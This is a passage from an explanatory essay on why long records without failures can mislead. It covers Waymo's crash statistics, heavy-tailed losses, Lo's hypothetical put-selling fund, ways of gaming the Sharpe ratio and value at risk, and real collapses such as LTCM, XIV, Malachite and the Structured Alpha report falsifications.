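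When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95% reduction would mean roughly 3 such crashes instead of 58.

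These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Some critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, including old ones, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Their objection is more about the cause of the improvement than about whether it occurred.

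The evidence is already strong for common crashes but still very limited for the rarest and worst ones. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, as Clubic notes. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. A single death would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would then need about 435 million miles to meet the standard. Waymo added 50 million miles in its latest quarter. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

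### When old trials stop counting

All these calculations assume that the trials are alike. In a message that Jones (2025) quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Lorenzo Strigini noted that the RAND argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. He still thought its conclusion was right, and change generally makes the problem harder. A software update may fix one fault and introduce another, and a new city has different streets. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that in the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Clean miles in Phoenix are useful evidence about Austin, but they can't be counted as equal to miles driven in Austin.

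The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Suppose a system completes 100 clean trials a year, and trials lose a fifth of their remaining value as evidence each year. The total value of the record is then 100 + 80 + 64 + …, which never exceeds 500, so the rule of three can't bring the limit below 0.6% however long the record grows. Evidence from financial markets probably loses value at least this fast in some cases. For example, the peso's quiet months in the 1950s were poor evidence about the pressure on it in 1976.

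### When the largest loss is still to come

The rule of three limits how often a disaster happens and leaves its size open. Size causes a separate problem when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones, though rare, are common enough to account for much of the average. Suppose a business has one loss a year, drawn from this distribution:

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the average |
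|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

The true average loss is 4.6 a year. Yet a hundred-year record has a 90% chance of containing no loss of 1,000 or more, and the average across such records is only 2.7. The sample mean falls below the true one in about 86% of all hundred-year records. It is still correct on average over many centuries, because a single loss of 1,000 adds 10 to the average for its century. Nassim Taleb has long stressed this asymmetry, and he and Pasquale Cirillo applied it to the death tolls of wars.

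Most of these records include a loss of 100, which may persuade managers that they have already seen the worst. An analyst could try to make up for the missing data by fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the ordinary years. Those years have a standard deviation of about 9.6, so under the fitted curve a loss of 1,000 would be more than 100 standard deviations from the mean and effectively impossible. Lo warns against doing this for hedge funds, whose returns are skewed and have far more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

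A long record without failures is still useful when the possible loss is capped. After 1,000 comparable trials with no failures, a failure rate above 0.3% is implausible. If a failure loses at most 150, the expected loss is at most about 0.45 per trial, and a strategy that gains 1 each time is very probably a good one. If a failure could lose 10,000, the same record is compatible with an expected loss of 30 per trial. Lowering that figure requires either a cap on the loss or other evidence, such as near misses or knowledge of how the system fails.

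## How selling insurance improves performance scores

A fund manager with no skill can earn an excellent performance score by selling insurance against a market crash. Lo illustrated this with a hypothetical hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. He applied one mechanical trading rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 and compared the results with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares.

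| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

With these returns, a dollar in the fund would have grown to about $27 over the eight years, compared with $3.67 in the index.

### The rule behind the record

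Every month, the fund sells put options on the S&P 500 that expire within three months. Their strike price, the level below which the seller has to pay, is about 7% below the index. This strategy takes no forecasting ability, and Lo thought few investors would pay hedge fund fees for it if they knew what the fund was doing.

The fund starts with $10 million and sells as many puts as the rules on deposits allow. An options exchange requires sellers to put up a deposit, called margin, which Lo calculates as

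margin per contract = 100 × (15% of the index − premium − gap between the index and the strike price)

He limits total margin to the fund's capital divided by 1.66 to allow for the collateral a broker would demand from a new fund.

On 20 December 1991 the index was at 387.04, and puts with a strike price of 360 sold for $4.625. The fund sold 2,300 contracts, each covering 100 units of the index, with a margin of about $2,639 per contract. It collected about $1.06 million, more than a tenth of its capital. Four weeks later the index had risen to 418.86 and the same puts were worth $1.125, so the fund had gained $805,000, or 8.1%.

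Each point the index finished below 360 at expiry would have cost the fund $230,000. A fall of about 19.4% from the starting level would have used up the premiums and all the capital. The index had fallen 21.8% in October 1987, about four years before the fund's first trade, but it did not fall nearly that much in any month between 1992 and 1999.

The margin formula also makes the exposure grow in good times. When the index rose in January 1992, the margin on the first batch of puts dropped from $6.07 million to $0.65 million, which allowed the fund to sell another 1,950. A month later the index fell by less than 2%, but the margin on all these puts jumped to $9.8 million, over the limit of $7.1 million, and the fund had to cut its position. In a crash, the same rule would force the fund to buy back puts just as their price soared.

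The record includes one scare. In August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, almost a third of its value in total. It gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. The index had fallen only about 14% over August and September, and a steeper fall could have ruined the fund before any recovery, so the episode was a weaker test of the fund than an investor might conclude.

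### The same exposure without any options

Requiring Capital Decimation Partners to disclose its holdings would immediately reveal its risk, because the list would show 2,300 short puts. Lo therefore constructed a second hypothetical fund that creates the same kind of exposure by trading ordinary shares.

His example follows one of the fund's 500 stocks, XYZ, for 25 weeks. The fund starts with 7,057 shares at $40 each, worth about $282,000. When the price drops to $36.50 in the third week, the fund raises its holding to 33,013 shares. It sells as the price recovers, and ends with 2,140 shares at a price of $40.125. These trades look like those of a cautious manager buying on dips.

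The fund is copying the payoff from selling a two-year put option on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. The seller of a put loses money when the share price falls, and the loss per dollar of decline (called the option's delta) increases as the price approaches the strike price. A trader can reproduce this payoff by holding a number of shares equal to the delta and adjusting it as the price moves. At $40 the option is so unlikely to pay out that 7,057 shares are enough. If the price were below $25 shortly before expiry, the rule would require almost 10 million shares.

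The small gains come from buying low and selling high when the price bounces back. Based on Lo's table, the XYZ position made about $67,000 over the 25 weeks, roughly what it made in the single week when the price jumped from $37 to $39.875. If the price keeps falling, the fund keeps buying with borrowed money. A gradual slide to $20 by the end of the two years would cost about $50 million. An overnight crash would cost less, because the fund would own only a few thousand shares at the time.

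A fund's disclosed positions therefore don't reveal its risk, which lies in the rule for changing them. Position reports covering 500 stocks would be even harder to interpret. Selling a separate put on each stock also brings in more money than selling puts on the index, because one company can collapse while the others do well. The track record would probably look even better than the first fund's.

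### Sixty months of a simpler fund

A simpler fund shows how much of a high Sharpe ratio can come from luck with the sample. Suppose its monthly return above the riskless rate is normally +1%, but has a 1% chance of being −30%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1% is added every month. The true average and standard deviation are

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.69%

√(0.99 × 0.01 × 31² + 1²) = 3.24%

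Suppose a strategy returns an average of 1% in a normal month, with a standard deviation of 1%, and has a 1% chance each month of a crash that lowers its average return by 31 percentage points, to −30%. Including crashes, its average monthly return is 0.69% and its standard deviation is about 3.24%. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives a monthly ratio of 0.213, or 0.74 a year after multiplying by √12. If no crash occurs during the period measured, the yearly ratio is 3.46.

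Over 60 months, the fund has a 55% chance of avoiding a crash and scoring about 3.46. It has a 33% chance of one crash, which lowers the score to about 0.41, and a 12% chance of two or more, which lowers it to zero or below. So five years of data almost never yield the true score of 0.74. The average score over all possible histories is about 2.0, nearly three times the true score.

A fund with the same true ratio whose returns follow a bell curve would have a five-year score between −0.2 and 1.6 about 95% of the time. If an investor ranks a hundred funds of each type together, and the insurance sellers' crashes are independent of one another, about 55 of the insurance sellers will have avoided a crash. Those funds will take roughly the top 55 of the 200 places.

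### The payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio

Selling insurance can also raise the true Sharpe ratio, because the standard deviation counts unusually good results as risk, just as it does bad ones. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which shares in an industry will beat the others. Between 1981 and 1999, buying the better half of each industry and betting against the worse half would have made at least 46% every year and 64% on average. Yet the Sharpe ratio was only 4.26, and in several single industries it was about 3 or lower, less than the insurance seller scores in a lucky five years. The gains, though always positive, varied from year to year, which held the ratio down. Giving up everything above the worst year's gain would have removed that variation and made the ratio infinite.

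A real manager can't throw away gains after the event, but can sell them in advance. Goetzmann and colleagues asked which pattern of payoffs gives the highest possible Sharpe ratio to a manager who has no forecasting ability but can trade options freely. For each possible state of the market, i, the best excess return is

x_i = m + (m / S²) × (1 − q_i / p_i)

where

S² = Σ (q_i² / p_i) − 1

In these formulas, p_i is the true probability of state i, and m is the average excess return, which the manager can set at any positive level by borrowing more or less. S is the maximum Sharpe ratio, and Σ is the sum over all states. The risk-neutral probability, q_i, is today's price of a contract that pays $1 in state i, scaled so that the prices for all states add up to 1. The ratio q_i / p_i measures how expensive a dollar is in state i relative to the state's probability. It is high in crashes, when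 people most want money, and low in booms.

The formula tells the manager to collect less wherever a dollar is expensive. A small invented market shows the result:

| State | True probability | Risk-neutral probability | Excess return on the index | Sharpe-maximising excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 25% | 20% | +15% | +9.75% |
| Normal | 70% | 70% | 0% | +2.25% |
| Crash | 5% | 10% | −30% | −35.25% |

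Both columns of returns average 2.25%. The manager has sold part of the gains from boom years and some extra crash insurance, and used the proceeds to raise returns in normal years. The Sharpe ratio rises from 0.229 to 0.245, the maximum possible in this market.

In their main example, Goetzmann and colleagues used an index with an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and a riskless rate of 5%. Prices follow the standard option-pricing model, in which the maximum for returns measured once a year is

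S = √(exp((0.15 − 0.05)² / 0.15²) − 1) = 0.748

The index alone has a ratio of 0.631. Selling 0.843 call options for each unit of the index, with a strike price about 1% above the starting level, raises it to 0.731. Owning the index and selling calls caps the gain but not the loss, much as selling puts does, and the manager could get the same score by selling 5.36 puts per unit at that strike price instead. Combining two ordinary contracts, short calls at 12% above the starting level and short puts at 12% below it, raises the ratio to 0.743 and achieves 96% of the possible improvement.

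The distribution of returns changes much more than the ratio does. Its skewness, which is negative when the long tail is on the losing side, falls from 0.46 for the index to −2.66 for the optimal payoff. Its kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme results are, rises from 3.4 to 17.8. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Still, the true improvement is modest, and when returns are measured monthly, the Sharpe ratio rises only from 0.192 to 0.194. In practice, samples without a crash have a larger effect. In the three-state market, the true ratios are 0.229 for the index and 0.245 for the optimal payoff. In a sample with the usual mix of booms and normal years but no crash, they appear to be 0.60 and 1.28, so the optimal payoff looks more than twice as good as the index. Goetzmann and colleagues suggested that this distortion, known as the peso problem, may be present throughout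 any part of the investment industry that rewards high Sharpe ratios.

Managers can also game the ratio by changing how much they borrow during the scoring period. Goetzmann and colleagues found that the best response to a bad start is to borrow as much as possible, so that the early losses are small compared with the returns that follow. For example, suppose a manager has lost money over the first 40% of the period and can achieve a ratio of 0.6 from then on. Heavy borrowing brings the ratio for the whole period, calculated from expected figures, to about 0.43, however bad the start was. After a good start, the manager should take less risk.

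Switching to another popular score doesn't solve the problem. Guasoni et al. (2011) derived the strategy that maximises alpha, which also consists of holding the benchmark and selling options on it. *The Hedge Fund Game* includes the appraisal ratio, which divides alpha by its own volatility, among the measures that are easy to game.

### Value at risk

Value at risk measures the tail directly. It is the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability, such as 1%. Banks widely adopted it in the 1990s, and from January 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, let large banks use it to calculate how much capital to hold against market losses.

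Consider a bet that gains 1 with probability 0.991 and loses 100 with probability 0.009. Because the chance of losing is below 1%, the 99% value at risk shows no loss, and it would still show none if the possible loss were 10,000. A trader with a value-at-risk limit can therefore risk a huge loss, as long as the probability of that loss stays below the threshold.

The 99% value at risk can even make spreading risk look dangerous. If the trader puts half the stake on each of two independent bets of this kind, the chance of at least one loss is about 1.8%, which is above the 1% threshold. The measure rises from zero to 49.5, although losing the full 100 is now far less likely.

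These figures assume that the trader knows the true probabilities. In practice, analysts estimate value at risk from past returns, often including correlations between investments. Lo showed how badly calm periods can mislead them. In his model, a shock hits every fund at once with probability 0.001, and its variance is ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary fluctuations. The funds' returns have an overall correlation of only about 0.01, so an investor who holds many of them seems well diversified, but when the shock comes, the correlation is about 0.91. Lo suggested asking for value at risk under specific market conditions. For example, a weekly value at risk of $10 million is less informative than separate figures of $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more and $1 million otherwise.

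Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), asked what a rational investor would do under a value-at-risk limit, which caps the probability of finishing below some floor at, say, 1%. The investor in their model wants the best possible spread of outcomes, and can trade continuously and buy or sell a payoff in any state of the market.

The investor's best plan divides the possible outcomes into three groups. In good states, wealth is above the floor, though somewhat lower than it would be without the limit. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst states, which have a combined probability of exactly 1%, the investor buys no insurance, because protection there is the most expensive and the limit doesn't require it. Paying for the insurance in moderately bad states also reduces wealth in the worst states,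 so the limit, which is meant to prevent large losses, makes the largest losses bigger than they would be without it.

This result applies to an idealised market and depends on how prices move. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou added sudden jumps to a similar model and found that the investor moves closer to full insurance, which reduces the problem. Even so, the incentive doesn't require dishonesty, because Basak and Shapiro's investor obeys the limit exactly and is only trying to do as well as possible within it.

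They propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. This makes losses in the worst states smaller than they would be with no rule. They found that, with reasonable assumptions, expected losses may be several times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under their alternative.

### Expected shortfall

The Basel Committee moved in the same direction in 2016, when its new market risk standards replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They differ when the most extreme losses are larger than a bell curve predicts.

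For the bet that gains 1 or loses 100, the worst 2.5% of outcomes consists of the 0.9% in which it loses 100 and another 1.6% in which it gains 1:

(0.9 × 100 − 1.6 × 1) / 2.5 = 35.4

A loss of 10,000 would give an expected shortfall of about 3,600. Splitting the stake over two independent bets leaves it at 35.4, so the measure doesn't discourage diversification. Expected shortfall can still hide differences within the tail. A bet with a 0.09% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected shortfall of 35.0, almost the same as the original bet, but only the 1,000 loss would bankrupt a firm with capital of 500.

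Checking whether a bank's figure is right is the harder problem. A supervisor backtests a 99% value at risk by counting how often losses exceeded it. A correct model should produce about 2.5 breaches in a 250-day trading year, and ten would be a clear warning. Testing expected shortfall means checking an average over the worst six days or so, and one enormous loss can dominate that average or be missing from it. The Basel rules still use counts of value-at-risk breaches to backtest banks' models.

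A position that normally gains 1 a day, but has a 0.1% chance each day of losing 1,000, has a true 97.5% expected shortfall of about 39. But 78% of trading years contain no loss, and an estimate based on one of those years would show no risk. Expected shortfall describes a known tail better than value at risk does, but it can't detect a tail that is missing from the data.

### A manipulation-proof score

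Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that managers can substantially inflate popular scores even when trading is expensive, and proposed one that they can't improve through trading tricks alone. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives its formula as

Θ = [1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt)] × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + r_t) / (1 + f_t))^(1 − ρ) ]

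Here T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each period in years, r_t is the fund's return in period t, and f_t is the riskless return. Σ is the sum over all periods, and ln is the natural logarithm. The investor's aversion to risk is ρ, usually set between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is a yearly return. A score of 5% means the fund's history was as good for that investor as a guaranteed 5% a year above the riskless rate.

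Each part of the formula prevents one kind of manipulation. A higher return in any period always raises the score, so throwing away gains never helps. Large losses lower the score more than equal gains raise it, so borrowing more doesn't automatically help. Every period counts in the same way regardless of what came before, so there is no benefit to changing strategy after a good or bad start. Rácz notes that a fund could sell one option, keep everything else in riskless assets and show an infinite Sharpe ratio if the option expired worthless. Θ would reflect only the small premium the fund earned.

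However, the guarantee applies to the expected score, which averages over histories with and without crashes. In any single history without one, the manager keeps the benefit. For the simple fund that gains 1% a month and occasionally loses 30%, with ρ set at 3, the results are:

| Score | True value | 60 months, no crash | 60 months, one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 0.74 | 3.46 | 0.41 |
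| Manipulation-proof score, per year | 5.3% | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| 97.5% expected shortfall, per month | 12.9% | 1.3% | about 20% |

If the rare loss were 100%, the true manipulation-proof score would be minus infinity, because no steady gain could compensate this investor for a chance of losing everything. The score calculated from a record with no crash would still be 11.8%.

Capital Decimation Partners also does well on this measure, scoring about 33% a year compared with roughly 10% for the S&P 500, based on Lo's monthly figures with ρ at 3 and a riskless rate of 5% a year. The score accurately reflects how good those eight years were for an investor in the fund, but using it to judge the strategy is misleading.

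Unusually good results can themselves suggest manipulation. Rácz describes a test for this called the doubt ratio, which Brown and others published in 2010. It estimates how averse to risk an investor would have to be to find a fund's record unattractive, and is roughly twice the average excess return divided by its variance, plus one. Brown and his co-authors treated values above 150 as a possible sign of manipulation. The simple fund's crash-free record has a doubt ratio of about 200, which is above that threshold. But if its monthly noise were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio would be only about 50, and the fund would still have a Sharpe ratio of 1.73. Capital Decimation Partners has a doubt ratio of about 20.

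A formula that uses only past returns must give the same score to any two strategies with the same returns, even if only one of them risks a rare catastrophe. This is true of the Sharpe ratio, estimated expected shortfall and any other formula of this kind, including those not yet invented.

Hidden exposures often leave traces before a disaster. The price of a traded put rises whenever the market dips, so its seller shows a loss even if the option never pays out. Capital Decimation Partners lost about twice as much as the index in August 1998, and someone comparing their returns could have guessed why. That comparison requires market data as well as the fund's own returns, and it works only if the exposure has a market price that responds to small disturbances. A mild tremor doesn't reduce the value of an earthquake policy on the insurer's books, and some hedge funds hold assets that trade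 so rarely that the managers largely choose the reported values.

An investor who knows which contracts a fund holds can calculate how much it would lose in a crash before its returns show any sign of the risk. On the day of its first trade, Capital Decimation Partners sold puts on 230,000 units of the index at a strike price of 360. An investor who knew this could have calculated that afternoon that the fund, which had $10 million of capital, would lose about $15 million if the index were 25% lower when the puts expired. For Lo's second fund, the investor would need to know the trading rule as well as the holdings.

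## Hidden tail risk in real funds, and what happened when the losses came

Lo's put-selling fund was hypothetical, but many real hedge funds have produced similar returns. In 2004 the economists Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik compared the returns of stock-oriented hedge funds with those from trading options on a stock market index, and found that many strategies behaved as if the funds were selling puts. Mark Mitchell and Todd Pulvino had found the same pattern in 2001 in merger arbitrage, which involves buying shares in companies that have agreed to a takeover. The fund makes a small gain if the deal goes through and a large loss if it collapses, and deals collapse more often when the market falls. Like Lo's second fund, a merger arbitrage fund can therefore have a put seller's risk without selling any options.

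Agarwal and colleagues later studied the sources of this risk in stock-oriented funds. The average fund scored 0.38 on their measure of tail risk. Funds whose returns resembled put selling more closely by one standard deviation scored 0.26 higher, or 68% of the average. Funds that tilted one standard deviation more towards shares that tend to crash with the market scored 0.13 higher, or 34% of the average.

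They had to infer the put selling from returns because large American investment managers must file quarterly reports of the shares and options they own, but not of their short positions, which include puts they have sold. The reports do support the rest of the explanation. Funds that owned crash-prone shares had more tail risk, and funds that owned puts on a wider range of shares generally had less.

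A hedge fund can also acquire tail risk from its lenders, even if its investments haven't changed. Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, the banks that finance their trades and hold their securities. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, tail risk rose more among the funds that used it as a prime broker than among other funds.

### What investors should have been paid

Between 1996 and 2010, hedge funds looked better than the American stock market on all the usual measures. Their returns were higher on average and less volatile, and their Sharpe ratios before fees were about three times as high. Their worst fall from a peak was about 20%, compared with 50% for shares. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, showed that a fund holding only cash and short puts on the S&P 500 could match the pre-fee returns and risks of broad hedge fund indexes.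 They allowed for trading costs and the deposits that option sellers must make.

In a further test, they chose the put-selling strategies using data up to June 2003 and examined the strategies' performance from then until the end of 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis. These strategies matched the risks and returns of stock-oriented funds better than standard models did. The standard models are linear, so if a fund usually loses 1% when the market falls 5%, they predict a loss of 4% when the market falls 20%. A put seller might lose nothing in the first case and a third of its capital in the second.

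Jurek and Stafford then asked what return investors should have demanded for this risk. The answer depends on how much of their money is in it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crash in which shares lose 50% and a hedge fund loses 40%. An endowment with 60% of its money in shares and the rest in safe assets would lose 30% of its wealth. If it moved half of everything into the hedge fund, it would lose 35%. In the simple model of risk aversion used earlier for the carry trade, with γ set at 3, an extra dollar after the crash is worth 1 / 0.70³, or 2.9 times its normal value, to the first endowment and 1 / 0.65³, or 3.6 times, to the second. Treating wealth in normal times as unchanged, the expected return above the riskless rate that makes a little more of the fund just worth holding is

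0.05 × 40% × (2.9 − 1) = 3.8%

for the first endowment, and 5.3% for the second. The fund is the same in both cases, but the second endowment needs more compensation because it already has so much exposure to the same disaster.

Large allocations of this kind were common. In June 2010 the Ivy League universities had 40% of their combined endowments in non-traditional assets, which made up only about 2% of the world's investable wealth. Standard models suggested that hedge fund investors needed a return of 0% to 3% a year above the riskless rate. They had earned more than 6% after fees, so their alpha seemed to be 3% to 6%. Jurek and Stafford calculated that an endowment with half its money in hedge funds needed 6.9% to 8.7%, which turns the alpha into a shortfall of 0.6% to 2.5% a year. On this account, the original figure was fake alpha, an apparent excess return that is really payment for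 bearing hidden tail risk.

The shortfall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so these investors may have been paid fairly. The calculation also takes their large allocations to hedge funds as given. An investor with a small allocation would have needed much less compensation, and may have done well.

### Evidence that the risk was well paid

Selling crash insurance was profitable over the same fifteen years, even though they included the Russian crisis of 1998, the collapse of internet shares and the crash of 2008. Jurek and Stafford's put-selling strategies earned 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year more than the matching hedge funds, which is close to other researchers' estimates of the annual fees hedge funds charged. Investors with 35% of their money in the strategies earned significantly more than they needed to compensate for the risk, while those with 50% earned about enough.

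Buyers of index puts seem to have paid somewhat more than a fair price, though Jurek and Stafford's estimate of the overpayment is at most a tenth of earlier estimates. They note that option sellers may expect worse crashes than the pair's model assumes.

The evidence on fixed-income arbitrage is also mixed. Duarte and colleagues generally found positively skewed returns in their simulations. The main exception was volatility arbitrage, which sells options on interest rates and profits if rates move less than the option prices imply. All its versions had negatively skewed returns, so the steamroller description fits it well.

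The description also fits the actual funds better than the simulated strategies. Between 1994 and 2004, two indexes of fixed-income arbitrage funds had skewness of −3.23 and −3.07, more negative than the −2.66 of the payoff that Goetzmann and colleagues designed to maximise the Sharpe ratio. Duarte and colleagues suggest that biases in the indexes and differences in borrowing between funds and over time may help explain the gap between the funds and the simulations. Borrowing at a constant level can't explain it, because that multiplies gains and losses equally and leaves skewness unchanged. But a fund that borrows heavily in calm markets and has to sell in a crisis can add a risk of rare, large losses to a trade that otherwise has a favourable pattern of returns.

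### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was the most famous casualty of this kind of borrowing. It earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, mostly from trades with very small margins. By the end of 1997, it had borrowed about $125 billion against less than $5 billion of its own capital.

Its largest losses came from swap spread arbitrage, in which a fund receives a fixed payment each year and pays out the gap between two short-term interest rates. The gap had a standard deviation of only 0.13 percentage points in Duarte and colleagues' data. The gap's average over five years seemed predictable to within a few hundredths of a point, and many traders treated it as a constant. If they were right, a fund that held the trade to the end was very unlikely to lose money.

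But a fund has to survive until the trade ends. If investors suddenly prefer government bonds to everything else, the market value of the position falls, and lenders demand more collateral. Duarte and colleagues calculated that a fund needed $15.80 of capital for every $100 of the ten-year version to keep its yearly volatility at 10%. In the worst month of their simulation, that fund lost 10.8% of its capital. With only $4 of capital for every $100, it would have lost about 42%.

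Russia's default in August 1998 set off a rush for safe assets. LTCM lost about $4.6 billion that year, including $1.6 billion from swap spreads, according to Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, cited by Duarte and colleagues. Salomon Smith Barney, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and several other firms held similar positions and also suffered major losses. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York eventually arranged a rescue in which fourteen banks and securities firms put $3.6 billion into LTCM.

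LTCM is mainly a case of self-deception. Its partners had much of their own money in the fund and lost most of it, so they are unlikely to have known how bad the risk was. They had data on how interest rates behaved when few traders needed to sell, and they underestimated how much the fund's size and its rivals' similar positions would matter when everyone needed to sell.

### Betting against volatility, February 2018

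The VIX index measures how volatile option traders expect the American stock market to be over the next month. Credit Suisse issued an exchange-traded note (ticker XIV) that gained when VIX futures fell and lost when they rose. Its value nearly tripled in 2017, when the stock market was unusually calm.

A note of this type has to adjust its position every day. Suppose it has $100 of capital and has sold $100 of futures. If the futures rise by 50%, it loses $50, leaving $50 of capital and a short position worth $150. To return to a one-to-one ratio, it has to buy back $100 of futures, which can push their price up further. If the price doubles in a single day, the note loses all its capital.

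On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, a large drop but far from a record. The VIX more than doubled, and the note lost over 90% of its value. Credit Suisse, which had warned in the prospectus that the note's expected long-term value was zero, closed it later that month.

LJM Preservation and Growth, a mutual fund open to ordinary investors, sold options on S&P 500 futures. It lost about 80% of its value in two days and shut down. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued its adviser and two executives, alleging that they had misled investors about the fund's risk and their stress tests. LJM and XIV lost money for the same reason on the same day, but if the allegations are right, LJM's investors had no warning like the one in the XIV prospectus.

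### Insurance that would never pay out, March 2020

Two years later, volatility sellers faced a harder test. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February 2020 and fell 34% in just over a month. *How to Lose a Billion Dollars Without Really Trying* (Orr, 2020) describes the losses at Malachite Capital Management, an American hedge fund, and at AIMCo, which invests public money for the Canadian province of Alberta.

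Both had sold crash insurance to large banks. In one common trade, a bank paid an investor to cover its losses from an extreme crash, without any upper limit. The trade used two variance swaps, contracts whose payout depends on the square of the market's volatility. The investor bought one with a capped payout and sold the bank one with no cap. If the cap applied at a volatility of 50%, the two payouts would cancel out at any level up to 50%, and the investor would keep the bank's fee. Above it, the investor's debt would grow quickly:

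| Market volatility | Amount owed, in units of variance |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0 |
| 60% | 60² − 50² = 1,100 |
| 80% | 80² − 50² = 3,900 |
| 100% | 100² − 50² = 7,500 |

According to Orr, many investors thought they were getting free money, because a crash large enough to trigger the payments had never happened. Banks were willing to pay partly because getting rid of this risk helped them pass the stress tests that regulators had introduced after the 2008 crisis. The risk moved to hedge funds and pension investors, which those tests didn't cover.

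Malachite had an excellent record, including a 22.3% return in 2016. It managed $600 million and borrowed to raise its bets to more than $1.5 billion. As late as October 2019, a consulting firm was recommending it to charities and universities as a "diversifying strategy". A rival trader told Orr that competitors who had studied Malachite's trades and turned them down faced a dilemma, because Malachite was beating them and attracting their clients. Malachite collapsed in March 2020, with losses about twice the size of the fund.

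AIMCo lost C$2.1 billion, a little under 2% of the C$119 billion it managed, and quickly shut the programme down. The man who built the programme had said on LinkedIn that he was its head trader, portfolio manager and committee chair, with full oversight of risk. Orr cautions that the man may have exaggerated, and it is unclear whether anyone else was checking the positions.

Orr reports no allegation that Malachite or AIMCo falsified anything. Malachite's founders seem to have believed in the strategy even after it failed. A person familiar with their thinking told Orr that they still saw the gains as large and the danger as small. The peso problem encourages this kind of self-deception.

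### Structured Alpha and the altered reports

Structured Alpha was a group of 17 private funds run by Allianz Global Investors U.S., a subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz. According to the SEC, about 114 institutions invested in them, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. By 2020 the funds had more than $11 billion under management and a staff of eleven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes in detail how the funds' managers hid the risk.

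Each fund promised the return on an index such as the S&P 500, plus an extra return from trading options. The managers told investors that they would protect the funds against a crash by buying puts with strike prices 10% to 25% below the market. In late 2015, they began buying cheaper puts with much lower strike prices, some of them 45% below the market and, at one point in 2018, as much as 66%. These puts gave less protection in a crash. If an index falls from 100 to 66 by the time the options expire, a put with a strike price of 75 pays 9 and a put with a strike price of 55 pays nothing.

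An affiliate whose staff were not paid according to the funds' performance produced daily risk reports, which included stress tests of one-day market moves. These reports showed large potential losses. Two of the managers, Gregoire Tournant and Stephen Bond-Nelson, altered more than 75 of them before sending them to six investors and to four consultants who advised about 35 more. Some of the changes, drawn from the Justice Department's account and from an SEC press release, were crude:

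| Item | True figure | Figure shown to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a stress test | 30.82% | 15.41% |
| Loss in another stress test | 30.95% | 10.95% |
| Loss in a market crash scenario | 42.15% | 4.15% |
| Loss on 24 August 2015 | 18.26% | 9.26% |
| Distance of a hedge's strike price below the market | 45.01% | 24.71% |

Someone had changed 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting the first 2. On another occasion, Tournant took a list of the fund's 576 positions and changed 31 of them from short to long, so that some puts the fund had sold appeared as protection it had bought. He sent the list to a potential investor, who then invested.

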